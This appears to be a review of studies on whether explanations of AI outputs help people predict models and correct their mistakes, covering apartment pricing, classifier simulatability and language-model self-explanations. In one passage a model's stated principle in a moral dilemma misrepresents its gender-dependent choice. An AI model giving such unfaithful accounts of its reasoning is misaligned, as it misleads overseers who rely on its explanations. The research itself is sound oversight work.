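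For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The published analysis implies a gap of about $37,000, which is small compared with a price of $1.5 million and with the spread of around $200,000 between participants within each group. Here, better scores on the proxy task went with slightly worse correction of a large mistake, at least for the two-input model.

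The apartment with two bathrooms gave a less clear result. The four groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price. In an unplanned analysis, however, people who could see the model's workings made worse estimates of the sale price. People with no model estimated this apartment's price better than people with any version of the model, although the model helped on ordinary apartments. Seeing the model's high price probably raised people's estimates.

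Forward simulation identified the worst of the four displays for routine work in this experiment. The visible eight-input model was the hardest to predict, and the people who used it also strayed furthest from its prices on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in their own estimates. But the easiest model to predict led to no better decisions than the others. Although the researchers found the pattern for the eight-input model after the fact, it appeared in both of the first two experiments.

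They then varied the procedure to find out why people with a visible model corrected its mistakes less.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of visible workings on correcting the extreme mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced all the apartments before meeting the model | No significant difference |
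| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's price, and a warning for half the participants | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The second experiment used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, to check whether New York's high prices had confused people. People with a visible model again stayed closer to its price for the three-bathroom apartment, this time by about $6,700. Relative to the price, that is nearly twice the gap in the first experiment.

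In the third experiment, participants first estimated the prices of all 12 apartments on their own. Only then did they meet the model and revise their estimates, without having to guess its prices. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the model a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Making the model visible also no longer did harm on unusual apartments, perhaps because people had already noticed the odd layouts while making their own estimates.

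For the fourth experiment, the researchers used only the two-input model and dropped the guessing step. They added an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Half the participants saw a message that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, participants who could see how the model worked again corrected its prices less than those who couldn't. With the message, seeing the model made no significant difference, and participants overall moved further from the inflated prices.

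These results are limited because they rest on a handful of unusual apartments, most of them invented, and on one kind of mistake. An invented apartment has no true price, so the researchers could only measure how far people's estimates moved away from the model's price. Estimates on a sliding scale are also hard to convert into hit and false alarm rates, because no point on the scale clearly marks a rejection of the model's price. And a model with a formula short enough to fit on the screen is very different from a language model that explains its answers in prose.

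Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also note a benefit of showing a model's workings that their participants had no chance to use. The researchers designed the strange apartments by looking at the model's formula, which makes it obvious that the model overvalues extra bathrooms. Understanding a model may greatly help people look for weaknesses before deployment, even if the same information distracts people checking one case after another. There are also theoretical reasons to prefer forward simulation when looking for weaknesses.

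### Where people direct their attention

Buçinca and colleagues explain their results by how much attention each task demands. In the proxy task, people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's verdict. In a real decision they can skip it, and because people tend to avoid mental effort, they may glance at the AI's answer and accept it. An explanation that works well under close study may therefore fail in practice.

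This could account for the weaker results with ingredient lists. Participants in the proxy experiment rated the lists as more demanding than the examples (2.94 versus 2.79 on a five-point scale). People making decisions may have skipped the harder explanation and trusted the AI instead. They may also have taken the longer reasoning as a sign of competence, which would explain why they trusted the AI more when it showed lists. But the difference in reported effort is small, and the researchers didn't measure attention in either online experiment, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

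A third study gave some support to the idea that attention caused the difference between the online experiments. In it, 11 people made the same decisions about fat in person while saying their thoughts aloud, which makes it harder to ignore the explanation. If the idea was right, these participants should have resembled the people who did the proxy task, even though they were making decisions. Their preferences were similar, with eight of the 11 preferring examples and ten finding examples easier to understand.

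A sample of 11 people can't establish much, since eight or more of them would choose examples about 11% of the time even if people had no preference. If 63% of people preferred ingredient lists, as in the online decision experiment, that would happen about 2% of the time. The result therefore suggests a real shift away from the online preference, but the two groups also differed in other ways, since the people in the room were mostly graduate students in their twenties. Many participants said that examples made errors easier to identify, yet they agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw examples. In the online experiment, examples had reduced such agreement.

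Spillner and colleagues provide better evidence that people skip explanations, although they didn't set out to study this. Participants looked at a university student's record and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. Some saw no explanation, while the rest saw the factors behind the suggestion as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students.

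In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction to choose a plainly wrong option inside one of the explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the hidden instruction. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. They spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

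Some of this skipping was sensible, because the hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. People who took less than two seconds over the final choice were right 75.1% of the time, while those who took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8%, probably because they slowed down on difficult cases. Spillner and colleagues concluded that their hidden test had failed to identify careless participants. The test did show that most people don't read every explanation in full.

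People skip explanations most when the AI agrees with them. This is a problem for oversight because the explanation may be the only warning when a person and the AI make the same mistake. In forward simulation the AI's answer stays hidden, so participants can't use agreement as a reason to skip the explanation.

But more attention doesn't guarantee better judgement. People spent about four times as long on the final choice when they saw a text explanation as when they saw none, and the text also made them more willing to switch to the AI's answer. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. The text persuaded them without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. These figures come from an exploratory subgroup analysis and may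 not hold up exactly, but they show why reading time alone is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

The apartment experiments point to a different problem with attention. In the first two, participants had to guess the model's price for every apartment before making their own estimate, so they couldn't ignore the model. Participants who could see the model's workings still corrected its largest mistake less than the others did, even though, under the attention account, having to guess should have helped them use what they saw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment. Their warning message helped because it directed people back to the layout.

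They also suspect that the guessing step affected the decision that followed. In those two experiments, a participant's guess of the model's price stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who could see the model's workings guessed its inflated price accurately, which may have pulled up their own estimates. People who couldn't see them often assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout and guessed too low, which may have protected them. Visible workings still did harm in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so this can't be the whole explanation. Measuring both tasks in one session is still risky, because the proxy task can change the outcome it is supposed to predict.

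In a pilot for the third experiment, participants gave a first estimate of each apartment's price before seeing the model's. Those with the visible two-input model gave estimates closer to the model's price, probably because they had learned its formula from earlier apartments and started to use it themselves. Learning the formula makes people good at forward simulation but worse at checking the model independently, since they will tend to repeat its errors.

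### Later experiments and replications

Two later projects also measured both understanding and decisions. In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), healthy participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and used an AI's advice to choose an insulin dose. The researchers compared no explanation with two kinds of explanation. The first was a rule stating when the advice would change, for example that the AI advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. The second was a pair of past situations, one in which the current advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had.

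Van der Waa and colleagues tested understanding in one experiment and decisions in another. They defined understanding as knowing how the AI would behave in a new situation and why, which is close to simulatability. They expected rule-based explanations to improve understanding and therefore decisions. These explanations did improve understanding slightly, but neither they nor example-based explanations led to better decisions than no explanation. Both kinds also seemed to persuade people to follow the AI's advice even when it was wrong. The researchers think this happened because both kinds describe a single decision and leave out the underlying reasons. Someone who knows that the AI changes its advice at 10 degrees can predict its advice, but still may not know whether 10 degrees is a sensible threshold.

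Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ran a two-part experiment with 274 participants. They compared advice without explanations to advice with feature attributions, examples or both. No style improved any form of reliance on the AI. Styles that included examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. This is a more serious failure than the one in the meal experiments, because a designer who followed the interpretability results would have favoured the explanations associated with more overreliance.

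Casolin and colleagues separate reliance from agreement by comparing each person's unaided answer with their final one. One measure they describe is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. If there are 40 such cases and people keep their answer in 30, the score is 0.75. Unlike an ordinary hit rate, this measure leaves out mistakes that the person and the AI both made independently, which an overseer would also need to catch.

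Examples helped people catch mistakes in the online meal experiment but were associated with people accepting more mistakes in Casolin and colleagues' work. Other studies also disagree. According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), one comparison found examples worse than feature attributions for appropriate reliance, while several studies found them better for detecting errors. Where examples helped, people had usually noticed that they didn't resemble the case being judged, as with the churros and the fries. But Casolin and colleagues also describe a bird identification experiment in which examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially misleading. Whether examples help may depend on how clearly they show the AI's typical mistakes, which a test of how well people predict its ordinary answers won't measure.

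Replications of the two main projects come mostly from the original teams. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both of their online experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reproduced their central findings with new participants and different prices, and showing the model's workings did harm again in the part of their fourth experiment that had no warnings. Independent teams have tested related questions with other tasks and explanations, but direct replications by these teams are hard to find. The participants in both projects were lay people, unlike the fraud analysts in later work on realistic tasks.

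The code and data behind *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* are public, so anyone can check the apartment results. In the first two experiments, each participant both guessed the model's prices and responded to its mistakes. An analyst might therefore be able to use the data to find out whether the better guessers in each group corrected those mistakes more or less than the other participants did. The published comparisons between groups don't show this.

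## Laboratory tests of predicting a classifier's output

Most experiments on forward simulation include no real decision. They test whether an explanation helps people predict the output of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "positive review" and "negative review". The score on this task has to measure what people learned from the explanation before it can be tested as a predictor of good oversight. The prediction task in the meal experiments did not meet this requirement, and in 2020 Hase and Bansal set out four design rules that guard against such failures.

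### What a sound test needs

The cases that participants predict must differ from the cases they see explained. LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's feature attribution method, can display the model's predicted probability, so participants who see a LIME explanation of the case they are predicting can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explanation and testing.

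The test also needs a baseline, because people learn a lot from examples alone. Hase and Bansal's participants predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in forward simulation before they saw any explanations. Anyone who measured accuracy only after the explanations would have credited them with all of that.

A prediction test should include equal numbers of cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. Hase and Bansal's classifiers were right 81% to 83% of the time, so a participant who always gave the correct label would have scored above 80% on ordinary cases, but would score only 50% on balanced ones. For counterfactual prediction, Hase and Bansal chose changed inputs that left the model's output the same half the time, so a participant who always answered "no change" would also score 50%.

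Even on a balanced dataset, people can make the same mistakes as the classifier. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the predictors and gave them only the task and the category names. On several balanced datasets, these predictors still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time, so they must have shared at least 40% of its errors. A person might likewise misread a sarcastic film review just as the classifier does, and without a baseline, researchers couldn't tell that the explanation had contributed nothing.

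Finally, participants must answer every case, because overseers usually can't skip the outputs that an explanation doesn't cover. Suppose an explanation states a rule that covers 20 of 100 cases, and people get 19 of those right and skip the rest. They score 95% on the cases they answered. If they had to guess the other 80 at even odds, they would score about 59% overall, which is worse than the 75% they might score on all 100 cases with a different explanation.

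In Hase and Bansal's procedure, each participant studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the same test cases a second time. Some of the improvement could come from practice or from seeing the examples twice, rather than from the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and assigned different people to each condition instead. They also added a control group that saw highlights unrelated to the model, to check whether any highlighting would make people pay more attention. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still uses the before-and-after design, applying it to language models.

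### Five explanation methods in 2020

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, trained them, and collected 2,166 of their predictions of what two classifiers would output. The classifiers were small neural networks, far simpler than current AI systems. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal facts to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

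The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME assigned weights to the five most important words or facts. Anchor gave a condition under which the model would very probably give the same answer. Decision Boundary showed small edits to the input that led step by step to a different answer. Prototype showed a known case that the model treated as similar. Composite combined the other four.

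One test item shows how an explanation could help with counterfactual prediction. The model had rated the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict its rating after "sucks" became "bothers" and a few other words changed. LIME had given positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which were still in the sentence, so participants could infer that the rating would stay positive. Five of six answers were right with LIME or Prototype explanations, compared with three of six before.

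Across both prediction tasks, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. On film reviews it raised accuracy by only one point. Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points across the two datasets but didn't improve forward simulation. No other method produced a clear gain, including Composite, which combined all the others.

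Even the two positive results are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal analysed the data once by dataset and once by task, making ten comparisons each time, and found one significant gain in each analysis. If no explanation had worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The 32 students completed 39 tests, about four for each combination of method and dataset, so LIME's success on the income data is based on 179 answers from a few people.

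Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. They gave LIME and Composite the highest ratings, but the researchers found no evidence that participants predicted better on cases whose explanations they had rated highly. The intervals were too wide to rule out a modest link.

### Whether the two prediction tasks agree

Researchers often report results from both forward simulation and counterfactual prediction as "simulatability". If both tasks measured the same thing, they should rank explanations in roughly the same order. Hase and Bansal's results allow a rough check of this.

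| Method | Gain in forward simulation (rank) | Gain in counterfactual prediction (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 (1) | +5.3 ± 10.6 (4) |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 (2) | +5.7 ± 7.9 (3) |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 (3) | +2.5 ± 11.6 (5) |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 (4) | +7.4 ± 9.4 (2) |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 (5) | +9.5 ± 8.6 (1) |

The gains are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, depends on the difference d between each method's two ranks:

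ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For these n = 5 methods, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 4 and 16, which sum to 34. The correlation is 1 − 204/120 = −0.7, so the methods rank in roughly opposite orders on the two tasks. A designer would choose LIME based on forward simulation but Prototype based on counterfactual prediction.

But the ranks are very uncertain. Unrelated rankings of five methods would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 23% of the time. The correlation between the gains themselves, which accounts for how close many of them are, is only about −0.4. In forward simulation, the best and worst methods differ by 8.3 points, with a standard error of nearly 7. Sampling error alone could have produced both rankings. The experiment therefore can't establish that the tasks rank the methods differently, but it also doesn't support treating the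 tasks as interchangeable.

Some disagreement is to be expected. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, the explanation stayed on the screen while participants made their predictions, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from 16 earlier examples, which some found difficult. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the case in question.

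Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found a similar effect of memory in an experiment with 340 people. Participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, using numerical weights for each attribute, a decision tree of if-then rules, or both. The rules were harder to recall than to read, which lowered accuracy in forward simulation, while the weights didn't have this problem. Hiding explanations during the test stops them from giving away the answer, but it also lowers scores for formats that are hard to memorise. An overseer can normally see the explanation, so a forward test run this way could lead researchers to choose the wrong design.

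The same experiment included a counterfactual task in which participants had to change one attribute to make the AI give a different answer. They did worse on this than on forward simulation because they had to reason backwards from the desired output. The type of explanation that helped most depended on the data. Weights helped most with wine, where quality depended roughly linearly on the attributes, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less linear.

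Forward simulation and counterfactual prediction may also need different information. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to forecast which properties of an explanation would matter for each task, then tested the forecasts on people. Faithfulness mattered for forward simulation. Robustness, meaning that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly, mattered for counterfactual prediction. An explanation can be strong on one property and weak on the other, so a study that reports better "simulatability" should state which task it used.

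### Why the image task matters

Colin and colleagues tested six feature attribution methods on 1,150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each method highlighted the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Participants studied five training images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations, and repeated this twice with new training images. They could look back at the training images during the tests, so they had less to remember.

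The experiment used three image tasks. In one, a classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves, and participants had to discover this bias. In another, it separated two families of leaves that laypeople couldn't tell apart by shape. The third task used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes. The classifier had misclassified half of them, and participants had to work out when it failed. The table shows accuracy for some of the conditions, averaged over the three tests.

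| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Highlights unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |

Grad-CAM added about 20 points for huskies and wolves but gave no significant benefit for leaves. Saliency was among the least useful methods for exposing the background bias but among the best for leaves. For foxes, no method beat the group without explanations. The unrelated highlights never helped much, so the gains on the husky and leaf tasks probably came from real information about the classifier rather than from extra attention.

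Colin and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness as the ratio of people's accuracy with it to their accuracy without it. This ratio is 1.34 for Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, and 1.13 for Saliency on leaves. It exaggerates the difference between the two, because people already score 75% on leaves without an explanation and so can't improve by more than a third. Mayne and colleagues measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement. By that measure, the gains are 0.54 and 0.39.

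The failure with the foxes is the most worrying result for oversight, because that task came closest to predicting when the classifier goes wrong. The researchers suspect that highlights show people where to look but not what the classifier detects there. Someone who learns that snow matters can apply this to the next picture, but someone who learns that the classifier relies on a fox's ears still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. Across the three tasks, explanations were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. This fits the researchers' suspicion, although three tasks are too few to confirm it.

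Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested even more directly whether people could predict a classifier's errors. Their 166 participants, mostly graduates in computing or related subjects, saw three highlighted images from a category and then predicted which of six further images the classifier would get right. They were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM and about 40% with LIME. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the study can't show whether either method helped because it had no group that saw no explanations. Participants' trust in the classifier didn't differ between the methods.

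Neither study supports choosing explanations by their mathematical scores. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, a standard measure of faithfulness didn't predict which methods helped people. In Kares and colleagues' study, the method that did best on four of seven mathematical measures didn't help people the most. However, the methods differed in how their highlights looked, so the effect of faithfulness alone remained unclear.

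### How correct an explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues isolated this effect in 2026 by inventing both the data and the AI. They preregistered their hypotheses and collected data from 200 people. Participants saw jagged line charts, each with a peak or valley that determined whether the AI would label the chart Class A or Class B. Random bumps of similar size made this feature hard to spot, but a highlighted region showed where to look. The highlight didn't reveal the class, so participants still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

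Four groups received explanations of different quality. In one group, the highlight covered the true feature completely. In the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the feature. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Correctness of the highlights | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
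|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell clearly between 100% and 70% correctness, then levelled off near chance. The researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55%. This suggests that highlights are almost useless below some threshold of correctness, but the researchers could not locate it. The 85% group scored 6.6 points below the 100% group, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Raising an explanation's correctness from 55% to 70% may therefore improve its mathematical score without helping users.

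In the 100% group, whose explanations were perfect, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many of the others stayed near chance. The group averaged 69%, so the remaining 28 can't have averaged more than about 60%. Lower correctness mostly reduced how many people worked out how to use the highlights, and nobody in the 70% or 55% groups scored above 75%. The average of 69% therefore describes few individuals well, and a designer would learn more from the share of people who succeeded.

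It isn't clear why so many failed. When asked what pattern the AI had used, six people in the 100% group described only the highlighting, so they may never have looked at the line beneath it. Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one, and two reported none. Some of those other 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words.

Every group received some explanation, so the study can't show whether poor highlights misled people or just didn't help them. Real explanations are also wrong in more ways than being shifted sideways.

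Forward simulation, which Baer and colleagues defend as a minimum requirement for explanations, is a reasonable way to screen out weak ones. The 70% and 55% highlights would fail, and it is hard to see how they could help anyone judge the AI. But whether an explanation passes can depend on the version of the test. Prototype explanations would have failed Hase and Bansal's forward test and passed their counterfactual one, and rules that people can't memorise might fail only because people can't see them during the test.

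Passing the test is much weaker evidence. The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment was always right, so there were no mistakes to catch. The researchers also chose abstract charts so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge, which people need to notice that an AI is wrong. In a different experiment, Chen and colleagues found that participants were more likely to agree with the AI when the task lacked cues they could have intuitions about. The conditions that make forward simulation a clean measure of learning therefore make it a poor test of whether people would stop a mistake.

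## Laboratory tests of predicting how a language model's answer changes

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which most people find easier to read than the weights and highlights researchers use to explain classifiers. Prose is also easy to believe, so it matters whether reading it helps people predict what the model will do next. The usual test is counterfactual prediction, in which readers predict the model's answer to an altered question. Results from forward simulation may not carry over to counterfactual prediction, since Hase and Bansal's five methods ranked in roughly opposite orders on the two tasks, though with wide margins of error.

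### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two properties. They have language models write several follow-up questions for each explanation, and keep only those whose answer a reader can infer from it. On the follow-ups that remain, they calculate:

simulation precision = follow-ups where the reader's inference matches the model's answer ÷ all remaining follow-ups

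simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining follow-ups

Precision measures whether the reader's expectations are right, and generality measures the variety of questions the explanation covers. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, for religious reasons, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect another "yes" for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered "no". The other rows in this table are invented to show the scoring.

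| Follow-up question | Reader's inference | GPT-4's answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No | Mismatch |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes | Match |
| Do restaurants in Riyadh serve bacon? | No | No | Match |
| Is it hard to find couscous in Casablanca? | None possible | Any | Left out |

Precision is 2/3, about 0.67. One of the similarity measures Chen and colleagues use for generality divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words across the two, ignoring common words such as "is". The first two questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. Neither shares a word with the third, so those pairs have a similarity of 0. The average over the three pairs is 0.17, so generality is 1 − 0.17, or 0.83.

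Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, using paid annotators who had passed a qualifying exam. The annotators' predictions had a precision of about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. The study had no group that made predictions without an explanation, so some of this accuracy may come from knowing the model's first answer. But the content of the explanation did matter, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it hadn't chosen.

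They also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent it seemed. Each question had four explanations, from two models and two ways of prompting, and they checked whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The average correlation was 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the type of correlation. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at only about 0.38 with one another, but noise of that size would weaken a real link without erasing it. People who choose between explanations by how convincing they sound will probably not end up with the ones that help them predict the model.

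Precision wasn't correlated with generality either, so an explanation that covers many new cases may be wrong about them. Precision also didn't depend on how well the models performed. The models were right less often when choosing the better of two replies to a user than when answering the yes-or-no questions (67% versus 76%), but their explanations were more precise (89% versus 80%). However, GPT-4 replaced the human readers on the reply-choosing task.

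Open-ended answers are harder to score, because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into items that the output would contain, such as "the key event". Annotators then checked how many of these items appeared in GPT-4 Turbo's output for a new input. The share was between 81% and 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. The news figure may overstate how well the explanations work, since almost any summary of a news story mentions the key event. The annotators also saw the output they were checking, so the study tested the explanations' consistency and only indirectly tested people's ability to predict.

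### What people gained from self-explanations

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth included a baseline without explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and wrote seven kinds of follow-up for each. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to these follow-ups, first without its explanation and then with it. Each explanation was either reasoning that GPT-4 wrote before answering or a justification it wrote afterwards.

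| How the follow-up was written | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| By GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| By Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| By changing a premise of the question | 36% | 40% |
| By adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| By replacing the key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| By strengthening or weakening a word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
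| All seven kinds | 61% | 63% |

The overall gain was two percentage points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could produce a difference this small unless very few answers changed between the two rounds. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

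The wording of the follow-ups mattered far more than the explanations. Accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on the follow-up. Small edits were easy because participants could often succeed by expecting GPT-4 to repeat its answer, but changed premises were much harder. In one case, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace bowling pins, and participants had to predict its answer if someone modified the Oscars to match the pins' size, shape and weight. GPT-4 had explained its answer by describing what Oscars and bowling pins are for, which doesn't settle the new question. Each percentage has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so the gains from explanations are too uncertain to rank by kind of follow-up.

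The researchers also used two AI models as predictors, or judges, and these appeared to gain much more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. The gains again depended on the kind of follow-up. The weaker judge usually gained most on follow-ups that replaced the key word with a related one, while the stronger judge gained most reliably on those that made a word stronger or weaker. The stronger judge had little to gain on follow-ups that added background facts, because it already predicted those answers well.

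These gains aren't comparable with the human ones, because people had to guess every time, whereas the AI judges could decline, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Explanations made the judges answer more often. In one test, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with a stronger or weaker word. Reading GPT-4's reasoning raised the share of questions GPT-4.1 answered from 39% to 66% and its overall accuracy from 33% to 56%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 85%. If both judges had flipped a coin whenever they declined, their average gains would have been roughly half as large, but still larger than the human gain. This is one reason for caution about letting AI judges replace people.

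### Evidence that self-explanations are informative

The most favourable results come from Mayne and colleagues, who scored explanations by the share of the possible improvement they delivered. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. In a typical case, the model decides whether a patient has heart disease from details such as age, chest pain and cholesterol. The cases in each pair differ in at most two features. The researchers drew both from existing data because computer-generated edits can produce patients who make no medical sense.

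Every model's self-explanations made the five AI predictors more accurate on average, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The benefit varied widely by subject, from 6% of the possible improvement on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. No predictor could have reached 100% accuracy, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For two of the models, the researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have been right 78% of the time for one and 91% for the other.

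Because of this variability, Herrewijnen and colleagues caution against judging an explanation by a single run. Asking a model for an explanation can also change how well it does the task, so a model that explains itself may behave somewhat differently from the one people use.

Mayne and colleagues also counted how often an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, and in 6% to 9% for the larger models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have made the wrong prediction and missed that gender affected the decision. An average gain can hide such cases, and the researchers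 warn that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

The researchers tested whether models have special knowledge of their own reasoning by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Self-explanations did slightly better in all five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 36% with self-explanations and 32% with borrowed ones, so around nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that an outside model could supply. This suggests that self-explanations work mostly as sensible guesses about why a model would give a particular answer, though that doesn't make them less useful to a reader.

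Prose explanations can also come from feature attributions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared these with self-explanations. Three small language models answered questions about short passages, and an AI judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. An attribution method identified the sentence or word that most influenced each answer, and a template turned this into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the average gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

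| Explanation given to the judge | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.6 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Influential sentence and word, reworded fluently by another model | 2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

Fluent wording again helped little, and the crude template helped several times as much as the polished version of the same evidence. But the large gains should be interpreted with caution, because the prompts that Hong and Roth published give the judge the questions and the model's first answer without the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore supplies facts that the judge lacked. The choice of sentence still mattered. For one model, quoting the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, compared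 with 4.5 for a random sentence. With a different judge, the gain from the most influential sentence was only 3.9 points. An overseer who has the passage might gain even less.

One model's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points when the judge predicted that model, and by about 18 points when it predicted the other two, so most of the gain seems to have come from information about the passage.

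In this experiment, reasoning written before the answer helped six times as much as a justification written afterwards. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the two types of explanation gave the AI judges almost identical gains, and Chen and colleagues also found no clear difference. A designer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the type of explanation matters, depending on which version of counterfactual prediction they ran.

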